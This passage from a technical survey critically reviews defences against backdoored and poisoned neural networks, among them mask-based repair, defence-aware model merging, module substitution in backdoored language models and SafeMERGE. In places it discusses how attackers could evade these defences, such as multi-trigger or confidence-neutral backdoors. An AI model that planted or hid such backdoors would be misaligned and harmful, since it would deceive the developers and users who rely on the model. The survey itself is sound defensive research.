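With one image per class, AWM reduced ASR to the level of a clean model for all five attacks, but accuracy fell by 13 points. Accuracy fell less on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. There, 43 images were enough to reduce ASR to between 0.3% and 7.1% for the same five types of attack, while accuracy fell from almost 99% to between 93.3% and 96.9%.

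AWM also did better than ANP on a small network. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the network's accuracy was 79.3% after AWM and 66.9% after ANP, compared with 86.1% before repair. But with 50 images, one nearly invisible trigger still worked on 45.4% of inputs to that network after AWM.

Chai and Chen's breakdown suggests that, with ten images and ResNet-18, the finer mask accounted for most of the drop in ASR, while the recovered pattern mainly helped to preserve accuracy. They started from ANP and added their changes one at a time. Replacing neuron pruning with soft weight masks, while still perturbing the network, cut average ASR from about 36% to 12.4%. Perturbing the images instead left ASR almost the same, at 11.8%, but raised accuracy from 66.8% to 75.7%.

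Chai and Chen also tried a simple adaptive attack. Since AWM searches for one pattern at a time, they planted three different triggers in a single model. After AWM with 500 images, each trigger had an ASR between 8% and 14%. They attribute this to the search moving on to the next trigger once the mask has weakened one. They left open whether an attacker who knew the details of the optimisation could defeat AWM.

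### Do the perturbations act like triggers?

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the model on perturbed images instead of masking it. SAU searches for perturbed images that the suspect model and a partly repaired copy both misclassify in the same way, then trains the copy to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the suspect model. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% for a patch trigger and 6.1% for a blended one.

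ANP, AWM and SAU assume that a computed perturbation acts on the same weights as the real trigger. The defender cannot check this without the trigger.

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) provide the best direct evidence for the assumption in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They perturbed images to cause any error, without aiming for a particular label. A clean CIFAR-10 model spread its errors evenly over the other classes. Backdoored models gave the attacker's label more than 40% of the time, whichever of the ten labels the attacker had chosen. The perturbed images also produced activations close to those of triggered images. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, extended the work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* and reported the same pattern across different types of backdoor.

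Mu and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear classifiers whose trigger is a fixed patch added to the image. It gives a lower bound on the fraction of the perturbation's length that lies in the trigger's direction. They conclude that the perturbation and the trigger are very similar, but the bound never exceeds about 0.38, so it guarantees some overlap but nothing close to a match. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks, which are not linear.

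These defences can miss triggers that change the image too much. SAU, the defence by Wei and colleagues, assumes that the difference between a triggered image and the original lies within the set of perturbations that the defender searches, and they limited the change to any pixel to 0.2. WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, changed pixels by up to 0.172 on average on CIFAR-10, and SAU removed it. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figure was 0.348 and SAU failed. When Chai and Chen allowed larger patterns in their own defence, accuracy fell, and they warn that raising the limit can also move the recovered pattern further from the real trigger.

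Many adversarial perturbations are also unrelated to a backdoor, since clean models have them too. Wei and colleagues compared SAU with ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model to resist any perturbation. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training left a blended trigger with an ASR of 38.0%, and the model's accuracy was 46.4%. SAU, which concentrates on the errors that the suspect model and the repaired copy share, reduced ASR to almost zero and kept accuracy at 51.5%. Some perturbations evidently overlap with the trigger, but a defence has to separate them from the rest, as Zhu and colleagues warned.

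Even a perfect imitation of the trigger would not help much if the backdoor and the normal task used the same neurons. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports such a case in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Its clean-label backdoor used neurons that the normal task also used, and removing the least active neurons did not eliminate it. The experiment did not test ANP, which had worked well against both clean-label attacks in 2021, so shared neurons may be a problem for only some clean-label backdoors.

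### Later tests

ANP performed much worse when other researchers tested it. Wei and colleagues gave it 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, five times what Wu and Wang had used in their main test, and measured an average ASR of 32.8% over seven attacks. The blended trigger still worked on 84.9% of images, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. The two tests used different versions of ResNet-18 and different amounts of poison, so the gap has no single obvious cause. On Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced average ASR to 20.8%, but accuracy fell from 56.3% to 41.3%.

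*TARE* (2026) shows that the pruning threshold can determine the result. In its experiments, the defender pruned as much as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy on their own clean data. This left an average ASR of 51% and removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 models. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons removed it from 5 of 8 models but ruined 2 of them. Clean accuracy was the only measure the defender could see, and it was a poor guide to how much to prune.

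Attackers have also adapted. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents a backdoor designed to be inconspicuous in the weights as well as the images, and it withstood pruning defences better than earlier attacks.

Researchers still use ANP and SAU as baselines, as in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), but the methods' early results do not carry over well to other kinds of model. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) found that ANP stopped a backdoor in a diffusion model but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* that ANP, AWM and SAU barely lowered ASR in most tests on merged classifiers.

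## Merging through a learned mask

ANP, AWM and SAU each repair a single-task network. Developers who merge models usually want one network for several tasks, and any of the models they collect may contain a backdoor. Defence-Aware Merging (DAM; Yang et al., ICLR 2025) repairs the network during the merge. It learns one mask for all the task vectors, and where the mask is low, the merged model's parameters move back towards the base model's. The defender needs a clean base model and unlabelled images from every task, but no clean reference model.

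### What happens to backdoors in a multi-task merge

Yang and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP-ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. They fine-tuned it for six tasks: recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), satellite scenes (RESISC45), land use in satellite images (EuroSAT), car models (Cars) and textures (DTD). For each task they made a clean model and a backdoored one. They inserted the backdoors with TrojViT, an attack designed for this type of network. Its trigger is several small patches in the image. On average, the backdoored models gave the attacker's label to 97.5% of triggered images. In the main test, the RESISC45 and EuroSAT models had backdoors and the other four were clean.

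Ordinary merging often left the backdoors working, which Yang and colleagues call backdoor succession. The EuroSAT trigger worked on every image before the merge and on at least 91.5% afterwards, whichever of ten merging methods they used. The RESISC45 trigger's ASR varied more by method. It fell to 24.5% with Fisher merging but was still 86.2% with plain averaging.

Averaging worked much better for Arora and colleagues, whose models had all learned the same task. In a multi-task merge, only one model has learned to classify EuroSAT images, so averaging shrinks the weight changes useful for that task along with the backdoor. The other five models probably act much like extra copies of the base model.

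The second finding, backdoor transfer, is that backdoors can affect tasks whose own models were clean. Each task appears to have its own trigger, made when Yang and colleagues attacked that task's model. The SVHN trigger worked on 36.2% of images with the clean SVHN model alone, and on 73.2% after plain averaging with the two backdoored satellite models and three other clean ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoors spread, and suggest that this happens when a backdoor sits in parameters that all the tasks use.

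Their other experiments had more mixed results. The table shows ASR after plain averaging, with a dash where the task's own model had a backdoor.

| Backdoored models in the merge | MNIST trigger | SVHN trigger | EuroSAT trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge, clean model alone | 20.8% | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| DTD | 36.8% | 72.0% | 83.6% |
| RESISC45 and EuroSAT | 36.1% | 73.2% | – |
| SVHN and DTD | 60.9% | – | 83.5% |
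| MNIST and Cars | – | 89.4% | 85.6% |

The EuroSAT trigger worked on about 85% of images regardless of which other models had backdoors, even when only a texture classifier had one. Merging itself probably caused most of that increase, by making the network less certain about satellite images. The results for the two digit tasks look more like real transfer. A backdoor in the SVHN model raised the MNIST trigger's ASR from about 36% to 61%, and a backdoor in the MNIST model raised the SVHN trigger's from about 72% to 89%. A merge of six clean models would separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues did not report one.

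Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with BadMerging, the attack designed to survive merging. On tasks the attacker had not targeted, the trigger changed 55.6% of the separate models' predictions and 69.6% of the merged model's. They counted any changed prediction, so these figures are not comparable with ASR.

Even without merging, the six clean models gave the attacker's label to an average of 24.78% of triggered images. Some of these are ordinary mistakes, but others may come from what Pawlak and colleagues call inherent triggers, patterns optimised to exploit weaknesses already in the base model. If TrojViT's patches work partly this way, removing the planted backdoor would not make them harmless.

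### Concrete, a mask designed for accuracy

DAM extends a method that had no security purpose. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Subspace Learning based Interference Elimination for Multi-task Model Fusion*, wanted to reduce interference between tasks. If one model raises a parameter and another lowers it, the two changes partly cancel in the merge and neither task benefits. Their method, Concrete, learns which parameters to keep and applies the same mask m to every task vector:

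θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(m⊙τ₁)/m̄ + … + λₙ(m⊙τₙ)/m̄

Here m̄ is the average mask value. Dividing by it keeps the merged model from ending up too close to the base model when the mask removes many changes.

The method draws each mask value at random, with odds that it can adjust:

mᵢ = σ((xᵢ + log(u / (1 − u))) / T)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature T controls how close the results are to 0 or 1. The method learns xᵢ. If xᵢ is large and positive, the merge nearly always keeps the change to parameter i, and if it is large and negative, the merge nearly always resets the parameter. Because the formula is smooth, gradient descent can adjust xᵢ, which it could not do if the result had to be exactly 0 or 1.

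Without labels, the method cannot measure accuracy during training. Tang and colleagues use the entropy of the predictions instead:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one class. If a model is already right most of the time, making it more confident usually makes it more accurate too.

The mask worked well for its original purpose. When Tang and colleagues merged eight CLIP models with fixed merging coefficients, it raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 77.3%. They also combined it with AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns the coefficients by minimising the same entropy. With a separate coefficient for each layer of each model, the mask raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.0%, compared with 90.5% for eight separate models. This layer-wise combination was the main baseline for DAM, and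 "Concrete" refers to it from here on.

### How DAM adds perturbations

DAM adds a second term, computed on perturbed images. On paper it has two masks:

min over M₁, M₂ of Σᵢ [ H(M₁; Dᵢ) + α · H(M₁⊙M₂; Dᵢ + Δᵢ) ]

H(M; D) is the merged model's average entropy on images D when the mask M multiplies every task vector. Dᵢ is a set of unlabelled test images from task i, Δᵢ is a single pattern that the defender adds to all of them, and α sets the weight of the second term. The task-shared mask M₁ is meant to reduce interference, as in Concrete. The backdoor-detection mask M₂ is meant to pick out parameters that respond to the perturbation. Multiplying the masks means a parameter keeps its fine-tuned change only if both masks keep it.

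In the implementation, however, Yang and colleagues set M₁ equal to M₂ to make the problem easier to solve, so DAM trains one mask on the sum of two losses. A defender therefore cannot inspect a separate map of suspected backdoor parameters, or tell whether the method reset a parameter because of a backdoor or interference.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every xᵢ to 0, so that keeping and resetting a change are equally likely.
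2. Draw a mask, apply it to all the task vectors and merge the models. Set every perturbation to zero.
3. Take a batch of unlabelled images from each task. Move the merging coefficients one step in the direction that lowers entropy on these images, and merge again.
4. Move each task's perturbation one step in the direction that lowers entropy on the perturbed images.
5. Take a new batch. Move the xᵢ one step in the direction that lowers entropy on the ordinary images plus α times entropy on the perturbed ones.
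6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds and use the resulting mask for the merge.

A mask value of 0 returns a parameter to its base value, and a value between 0 and 1 moves it partway there. The defence requires a clean base model, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Using one mask for all the models also has drawbacks. If the EuroSAT model has a backdoor on parameter C, resetting C also removes the other five models' changes to C. Dividing by m̄ then magnifies whatever the mask keeps. If the mask averages 0.5 and misses a backdoor change of 0.8, that change grows to 1.6 before the merging coefficient scales it down. The coefficients can partly offset this because they are separate for each model and layer.

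### What confidence on perturbed images establishes

In DAM, steps 4 and 5 both lower the same entropy, whereas ANP and AWM search for a perturbation that *raises* the loss and then adjust the mask to lower it. The equation and pseudocode in the DAM paper agree that both steps lower the entropy, so a misprint is unlikely.

Step 4 makes some sense. A trigger usually makes a backdoored model very confident in the attacker's label, so a search for patterns that increase confidence could plausibly find something similar to the trigger.

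Step 5 is harder to justify, because entropy depends on how confident a prediction is and not on whether it is right. If a model choosing between ten classes gives one class a probability of 99% and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.08, whether that class is the correct one or the attacker's label. If the model gives 60% to one of these two and 40% to the other, the entropy is 0.67, and the mask can lower it by moving the prediction in either direction. The more closely the perturbation imitates the trigger, the more predictions will already favour the attacker's label. Making the model more confident in those predictions could strengthen the backdoor.

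The extra term could still help when the perturbation is mild, because most perturbed images would then be classified correctly and raising confidence would make those predictions more stable. But high confidence on a perturbed image shows only that one class scores well above the rest. The defender would need labels to learn whether that class is correct, although they could at least check without labels that each perturbed image gets the same prediction as the original. Zhu and colleagues' newer defence, a true min-max method, uses labels to search for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct class, then trains against it.

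Yang and colleagues rely on earlier evidence from Wei, Niu and their co-authors that perturbations can act like triggers. But those perturbations were designed to cause errors in a single-task model, and the finding may not hold for patterns designed to increase a merged model's confidence.

As printed, the pseudocode also fails to limit the perturbation's size. It applies the limit while the perturbation is still zero, then takes the gradient step and uses the result without checking it again.

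Yang and colleagues also argue theoretically that DAM reaches an optimal trade-off between performance and safety, with α setting the balance. Their argument depends on both losses being convex, which is rarely true of neural networks. They also measure safety by entropy on perturbed images, so even a perfect solution could leave in place a backdoor that produces confident predictions.

### Results with two and four backdoored models

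The table gives the ASR for each task in the two main tests. A dagger marks tasks whose own model had a backdoor.

| | Clean model alone | Concrete, two backdoors | DAM, two backdoors | Concrete, four backdoors | DAM, four backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 24.4% | 95.7%† | 85.6%† | 89.1%† | 82.6%† |
| RESISC45 | 42.1% | 46.0%† | 43.4%† | 61.3%† | 32.3%† |
| MNIST | 20.8% | 16.4% | 14.6% | 25.3%† | 18.5%† |
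| Cars | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.3%† | 2.4%† |
| SVHN | 36.2% | 44.7% | 47.1% | 68.6% | 57.6% |
| DTD | 22.8% | 22.2% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| **Average ASR, all six** | 24.78% | 37.66% | 35.77% | 44.83% | 36.06% |
| **Average ASR, backdoored tasks** | – | 70.83% | 64.47% | 44.51% | 33.95% |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 91.19% | 85.93% | 85.23% | 86.59% | 85.86% |

With two backdoored models, DAM lowered the average attack success rate across the six tasks by only 1.9 points, to 35.77%. Four of the six tasks had clean models, which makes this average look moderate. On the two backdoored tasks, the triggers still worked on 64.47% of images. EuroSAT accounts for about ten of the eleven points between DAM's average and the clean models' 24.78%.

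DAM evidently left a large part of both the RESISC45 and EuroSAT backdoors in place. RESISC45's ASR of 43.4% is close to the clean model's 42.1%, but merging changes the ASR to expect without a backdoor. In three other tests, where both satellite models were clean and other models had backdoors, the RESISC45 trigger worked on only 10% to 14% of images after DAM, and the EuroSAT trigger on 39% to 57%. Averaged over the two tasks, ASR was between 26% and 35% in those tests, compared with 64.47% when both models had backdoors.

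The improvement was larger with four backdoored models, where average ASR was 8.8 points lower than with Concrete. Most of this reduction came from RESISC45 and SVHN. The Cars model's backdoor had already disappeared under Concrete, so DAM had nothing left to remove, and the EuroSAT trigger still worked on 82.6% of images. Oddly, DAM reduced the RESISC45 trigger's ASR further when more of the models had backdoors. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so chance may partly explain this.

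DAM's average accuracy was about 0.7 points lower than Concrete's in both tests. With two backdoored models, DAM scored 69.3% on Cars, compared with 75.0% for Concrete, while accuracy on the other tasks differed between the two methods by about a point or less. The separate clean models averaged 91.19%, so merging itself reduced accuracy considerably more than using DAM instead of Concrete did.

Yang and colleagues also tested the contribution of each mask:

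| Masks used | Two backdoors: ASR, accuracy | Four backdoors: ASR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (AdaMerging) | 37.08%, 85.47% | 40.71%, 85.61% |
| Task-shared only (Concrete) | 37.66%, 85.93% | 44.83%, 86.59% |
| Backdoor-detection only | 37.04%, 80.25% | 40.12%, 80.15% |
| Both (DAM) | 35.77%, 85.23% | 36.06%, 85.86% |

Since the full method uses a single mask, this is a comparison of the two losses. Concrete's mask improved accuracy slightly but made the merged model more vulnerable, especially with four backdoors. The perturbation loss alone barely changed ASR and lowered accuracy by more than five points. If it could locate backdoor parameters reliably, it should have lowered ASR by itself. Only the combination helped, and the experiments don't show why. The perturbed images may act as extra, noisier training data and stop the mask from fitting the ordinary images too closely.

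### Is the reduction really 2 to 10 points?

Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that DAM lowers ASR by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. They tested seven combinations of backdoored models. The table compares the average ASR across six tasks for DAM and the two strongest merging methods without a defence.

| Models with backdoors | AdaMerging | Concrete | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|
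| RESISC45, EuroSAT | 37.1% | 37.7% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, Cars, RESISC45, EuroSAT | 40.7% | 44.8% | 36.1% |
| RESISC45, EuroSAT (a different attack for each) | 36.6% | 35.5% | 31.2% |
| MNIST, Cars | 28.0% | 28.3% | 26.0% |
| SVHN, DTD | 30.2% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| DTD | 26.0% | 28.4% | 24.0% |
| RESISC45, EuroSAT (larger CLIP model) | 24.0% | 23.8% | 20.1% |

The claim is roughly accurate when DAM is compared with Concrete. DAM reduces ASR by 1.9 to 8.8 points over all six tasks and by 2.2 to 10.6 points over the backdoored ones, while accuracy falls by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But Concrete is a favourable baseline, because AdaMerging had a lower ASR than Concrete in four of the seven tests. A developer who chose the safer of the two would reduce ASR by only 1.3 to 4.6 points by switching to DAM.

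DAM had the lowest average ASR in all seven tests, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small compared with the ASR that remains. The test with two different attacks deserves less weight than the others. It used the BadViT attack instead of TrojViT on the RESISC45 model, yet for eight merging methods the RESISC45 trigger's ASR matches the earlier TrojViT test to two decimal places. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce identical results, so some of the figures may have come from the earlier test by mistake.

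DAM's lead over the methods that repair a model after merging is also modest. With two backdoored models, average ASR was 37.28% after ANP, 37.15% after AWM and 37.11% after SAU, almost the same as AdaMerging without repair. With four backdoored models, SAU reached 39.51%, and ANP and AWM again made almost no difference. Across the six tests that included SAU, DAM's average ASR was between 0.5 and 3.5 points lower than SAU's. DAM also works without labels, and it took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 44 to 49 minutes for merging and then repairing.

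Adding clean models lowered the ASR more than the mask did. Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each task that had a backdoored one. With two backdoored models, plain averaging then gave an ASR of 29.51%, compared with 35.77% for DAM without the extra models. DAM with the extra models reached 24.52%, about the same as the separate clean models. With four backdoored models and four clean partners, averaging gave 33.58% and DAM gave 27.11%. Clean partners are not always available, and Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, criticise DAM for typically needing three to six models even without them.

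### Attacks designed for merging

Yang and colleagues also added BadMerging to their two main tests. Average ASR rose from 35.77% to 36.35% with two backdoored models, and from 36.06% to 37.11% with four. They conclude that DAM defends against the attack.

That would be impressive, since Zhang and colleagues, who designed BadMerging, measured success rates of 93% to almost 100% against AdaMerging, on which DAM is based. If BadMerging had raised one task's ASR from 25% to 95%, the six-task average would have risen by nearly 12 points. But Yang and colleagues report only the average. They give no separate result for BadMerging's own trigger and no result for the same merge without DAM. A small rise could mean that DAM blocked the attack, or that the test did not measure the attack's main effect.

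In their 2026 comparison, Zhu and colleagues tested SAU, which relies on perturbations as DAM does, but they did not test DAM itself. Against BadMerging, SAU lowered the ASR on the targeted task from 98.4% to 63.0%, while average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 47.0%. When they strengthened the attack to resist their own defence, the ASR after SAU was 99.2%. Nobody appears to have tested DAM against an attacker who knows how it trains its mask. Such an attacker might try to make the model equally confident with and without the trigger, so that training the mask on the entropy loss would not reset the backdoor's parameters.

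## Replacing chosen modules or layers with trusted ones

DAM trains its mask on the model's confidence, which cannot separate a correct prediction from the attacker's label. Guided Module Substitution (GMS) uses a more direct signal and works with larger pieces. It replaces whole modules of a backdoored language model with the same modules from one other model, and tests each replacement on examples that are probably poisoned. Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) present it in *Cut the Deadwood Out*. (This is not the Tong behind *BadJudge*.)

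In their setting, the defender has trained a model on data from an unreliable source and later suspects a backdoor. The defender still has the training data, or about 1% of it, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. The defender also needs a proxy model with the same architecture, trained for a similar task. For a classifier trained on the SST-2 film reviews, the proxy was usually a model trained on IMDB reviews.

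### How the search works

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has six large weight matrices. Four are in the attention mechanism (query, key, value and output), and two are in the feed-forward network. GMS treats each matrix as a module. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and therefore 144 modules, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to combine the suspect model with the proxy.

To compare combinations, GMS gives each candidate model a score:

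score = (1 − α) · (fall in ASR) + α · (1 − fall in accuracy)

The falls in ASR and accuracy are both relative to the suspect model. With the default α of 0.4, a fall of one percentage point in ASR offsets a fall of 1.5 points in accuracy. A candidate that lowers ASR by 95 points and accuracy by 6 scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.946, while one that lowers ASR by 60 points and accuracy by 1 scores only 0.756.

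The defender has no certified data for measuring either quantity, so GMS estimates them from two small samples of the suspect training data:

- **Accuracy** comes from a random sample, on the assumption that most training examples are clean. In the main experiments, about a fifth of this "clean" set was poisoned.
- **ASR** comes from the examples on which the suspect model is most confident, because backdoored models tend to be unusually sure of poisoned inputs. GMS counts how often a candidate gives the label recorded in the training data, which for a poisoned example is the attacker's label.

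The search then goes as follows:

1. Replace all the modules with the proxy's.
2. Build a set of candidates. Each one restores the suspect model's weights either for one module type in all the replaced layers (every query matrix, for example) or for one whole layer.
3. Score the candidates and continue from the best one, even if it scores lower than the previous round's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until five rounds in a row bring no new best score, or until only one module type in one layer is still replaced.
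5. Return the best-scoring model found in any round.

This requires at most a few hundred candidates and takes about four minutes on one graphics processor for RoBERTa-large. Because of the shortcut, GMS always replaces the same module types in every layer it changes. It cannot, for example, take only the query matrix from layer 3 and only the output matrix from layer 9. It also never replaces word embeddings, so it might miss Embedding Poisoning. Tong and colleagues tested only attacks that poison the training data.

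In a preprint of the paper, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) called the method Greedy Module-Substitution and tested it only on RoBERTa-large and BERT. They selected the probably poisoned examples with SEEP, an existing detector that tracks how a model's predictions develop during training. The published version instead describes a simple ranking by confidence. But the main RoBERTa-large results are identical to the decimal in both versions, so the two descriptions may refer to the same procedure.

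### Results by attack

The table gives ASR on RoBERTa-large, averaged over three runs, with 20% of the training data poisoned.

| | Rare word (BadNets) | Inserted sentence (InsertSent) | Synonyms (LWS) | Unusual grammar (HiddenKiller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 (film reviews)** | | | | |
| No defence | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Plain average with the proxy | 84.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 56.2% |
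| GMS | 4.5% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| Clean model | 4.1% | 2.2% | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| **AG News (news topics)** | | | | |
| No defence | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Plain average with the proxy | 92.7% | 97.8% | 78.0% | 90.9% |
| GMS | 2.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Clean model | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Learnable Word Substitution (LWS) is especially hard to defend against because its synonyms leave no odd word or sentence for a filter to find. On SST-2, GMS reduced ASR to 9.7%, slightly below the clean model's level. Plain averaging was the next best defence that left a working classifier, with an ASR of 58.8%. Z-Def, which looks for words suspiciously tied to one label, left ASR at 97.3%. The paper's text attributes the 58.8% to Z-Def, but its table shows that the figure belongs to averaging.

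GMS also did well against LWS on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where ASR fell from 96.0% to 14.0%. It had little advantage on the offensive tweets in OLID, where LWS still worked on 52.2% of inputs, compared with 57.5% after TIES-merging and 45.6% for a clean model. Against HiddenKiller on the same tweets, Z-Def did better than GMS, with an ASR of 53.9% compared with 64.2%.

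These figures do not show whether the suspect model was worth repairing, because the defender already has a proxy for a similar task, and that proxy was clean in the main experiments.

| Task | Accuracy of the proxy alone | Accuracy after GMS | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.1% | 91.2–92.5% | 95.9% |
| OLID | 84.4% | 84.2–85.0% | 84.9% |
| MNLI | 84.1% | 86.3–86.5% | 87.6% |
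| AG News | 70.2% | 90.4–92.6% | 95.4% |

GMS clearly recovered something valuable from the suspect model on AG News, where the proxy was a poor substitute because it had been trained on BBC articles. On OLID, the defender could have used the proxy and skipped the search. The two or three points gained on SST-2 and MNLI might justify four minutes of computing.

A defender who has all the training data can also filter it and retrain. On SST-2, Z-Def matched GMS on ASR for the two simpler triggers and kept accuracy near 96%. Filtering with SEEP and retraining gave an ASR of 24.3% and accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 9.7% and 91.7% for GMS. The paper describes this as a BadNets test, but its GMS figures are the ones reported elsewhere for LWS.

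Tong and colleagues also applied GMS to Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, replacing only the LoRA weights. The success rate of the LWS attack fell from about 99% to 12.2%, 3.8% and 16.4% respectively, close to or below the clean models' levels. Accuracy was about five points lower than for clean models. The task was still classifying film reviews, so the results do not cover backdoors in free-text generation.

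Replacing modules seems to remove a backdoor more thoroughly than averaging does. Tong and colleagues tried to revive the backdoor by fine-tuning repaired SST-2 models on 0.1% of the poisoned training set (about 67 examples, 13 of them poisoned). ASR rose from 84.4% to 98.2% after plain averaging, but only from 3.8% to 11.9% after GMS. In a model that never had a backdoor, it rose from 4.1% to 9.5%.

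The choice of modules may not be very specific to each backdoor. On SST-2, Tong and colleagues took the modules that GMS had chosen to replace against BadNets and replaced the same ones in models with other backdoors. ASR was 9.8% for InsertSent, 22.3% for LWS and 13.2% for HiddenKiller. These rates are higher than with a separate search for each attack, particularly for LWS, but much lower than with averaging. They conclude that each task has a set of replacements that works against several attacks. If so, GMS works partly by finding modules whose replacement disrupts backdoors in general, rather than by locating one particular backdoor.

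### Imperfect data

Since neither sample is pure, both of GMS's estimates mix ASR with accuracy. Let p be the poisoned share of the "clean" set and q the truly poisoned share of the "poison" set. Then:

estimated accuracy = p · ASR + (1 − p) · accuracy

estimated ASR = q · ASR + (1 − q) · accuracy

Substituting these into the score shows that it rewards a lower ASR only if αp < (1 − α)q, and higher accuracy only if α(1 − p) > (1 − α)(1 − q). With the default α and a fifth of the "clean" set poisoned, at least 47% of the "poison" set must really be poisoned for both conditions to hold.

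Tong and colleagues then raised the poisoned share of the "clean" set. On AG News, GMS worked with up to 70% poison, but at 80% the final ASR was 99.8%. On SST-2, ASR never exceeded 5.2%, even with 90% poison. However, from 40% poison upwards every search ended with the proxy's accuracy, 89.1%, so GMS had probably taken almost everything from the proxy.

The same thing seems to happen when both samples are completely clean. ASR was 4.7% and accuracy was 88.3%, and Tong and colleagues explain that the search starts with the backdoor already removed. But when p and q are both zero, their formula lowers the score by 0.2 for every unit of accuracy gained, so GMS favours less accurate models. The result was safe here because the search started from a safe model, made almost entirely of clean proxy modules.

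Attackers could try to exploit the way GMS selects its data by designing a backdoor that works without making the model unusually confident. Few poisoned examples would then enter the "poison" set, and q could fall below the required level. The paper reports no attack designed to do this. Lower poisoning rates may also make the selection harder. With BadNets on SST-2, ASR after GMS rose from 4.5% to 12.4% when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data instead of 10%.

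### A compromised proxy

Tong and colleagues say that the proxy can also have a backdoor, as long as it differs from the suspect model's. They tested four pairs of models. The ASR column gives the attack success rate for the suspect model's own trigger.

| Suspect model's trigger | Proxy's trigger | ASR before and after GMS | Accuracy after GMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Unusual grammar | 100.0%, 4.5% | 95.3% |
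| Unusual grammar | Rare word | 96.7%, 14.0% | 95.9% |
| Rare word | Different rare word | 100.0%, 6.8% | 87.8% |
| Rare word | Same rare word | 100.0%, 100.0% | 95.8% |

The last row is unsurprising, since both models contribute the same backdoor. The other three are less reassuring than they look, because Tong and colleagues did not report whether the *proxy's* trigger worked in the repaired model. GMS selects its poisoned examples from the suspect model's training data, so it does not test for a different trigger in the proxy and may select the modules that respond to it. In the third pair, the repaired model's accuracy was almost the same as the proxy's 87.7%, so it may have been mostly the proxy, including its backdoor. Li and colleagues go further and switch modules among models that are all untrusted.

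In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) try to trace the backdoor through the network instead of testing replacements. They use activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another, to see which modules pass on the triggered behaviour. They combine this with estimates of curvature, then make small, low-rank corrections to the most influential modules. They report that this greatly reduced malicious responses in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whether the trigger was at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt, and preserved normal behaviour. This result is for a single small model, and tracing a trigger's effect this way presumably requires prompts that contain the trigger.

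### SafeMERGE: replacing layers that drift from safety training

Selective merging can also repair accidental damage. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 27.8% of harmful prompts, up from 5.0%. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) designed *SafeMERGE* for this problem. Because the problem involves no attacker or trigger, the defender can measure the damage directly with ordinary harmful prompts.

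The method needs a safe model to merge with. Djuhera and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the original chat model on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. This safe model can be reused for any number of tasks. They trained both it and the task model with LoRA, which in their setup adds an update to the query and value matrices of each transformer layer. They count each updated matrix as a separate layer, so the Llama models have 64 layers and the Qwen models have 56.

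For each of these, SafeMERGE compares the fine-tuning update with the change that safety training originally made:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

similarity = cos(ΔW_task, C·ΔW_task)

W_aligned comes from the chat model and W_unaligned from the version released without that training. V is therefore the change that turned one into the other. Multiplying by C keeps the parts of the task update that lie in the directions V uses most, and shrinks the rest. If the result still points roughly the same way as the original update, the similarity is close to 1 and SafeMERGE leaves the layer alone. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, it merges the layer with the safe model's:

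ΔW_merged = w · ΔW_task + (1 − w) · ΔW_safe

Suppose safety training changed a layer in only the first of two directions. A task update of (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8, and an update of (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6. With τ at 0.7, SafeMERGE keeps the first update and merges the second.

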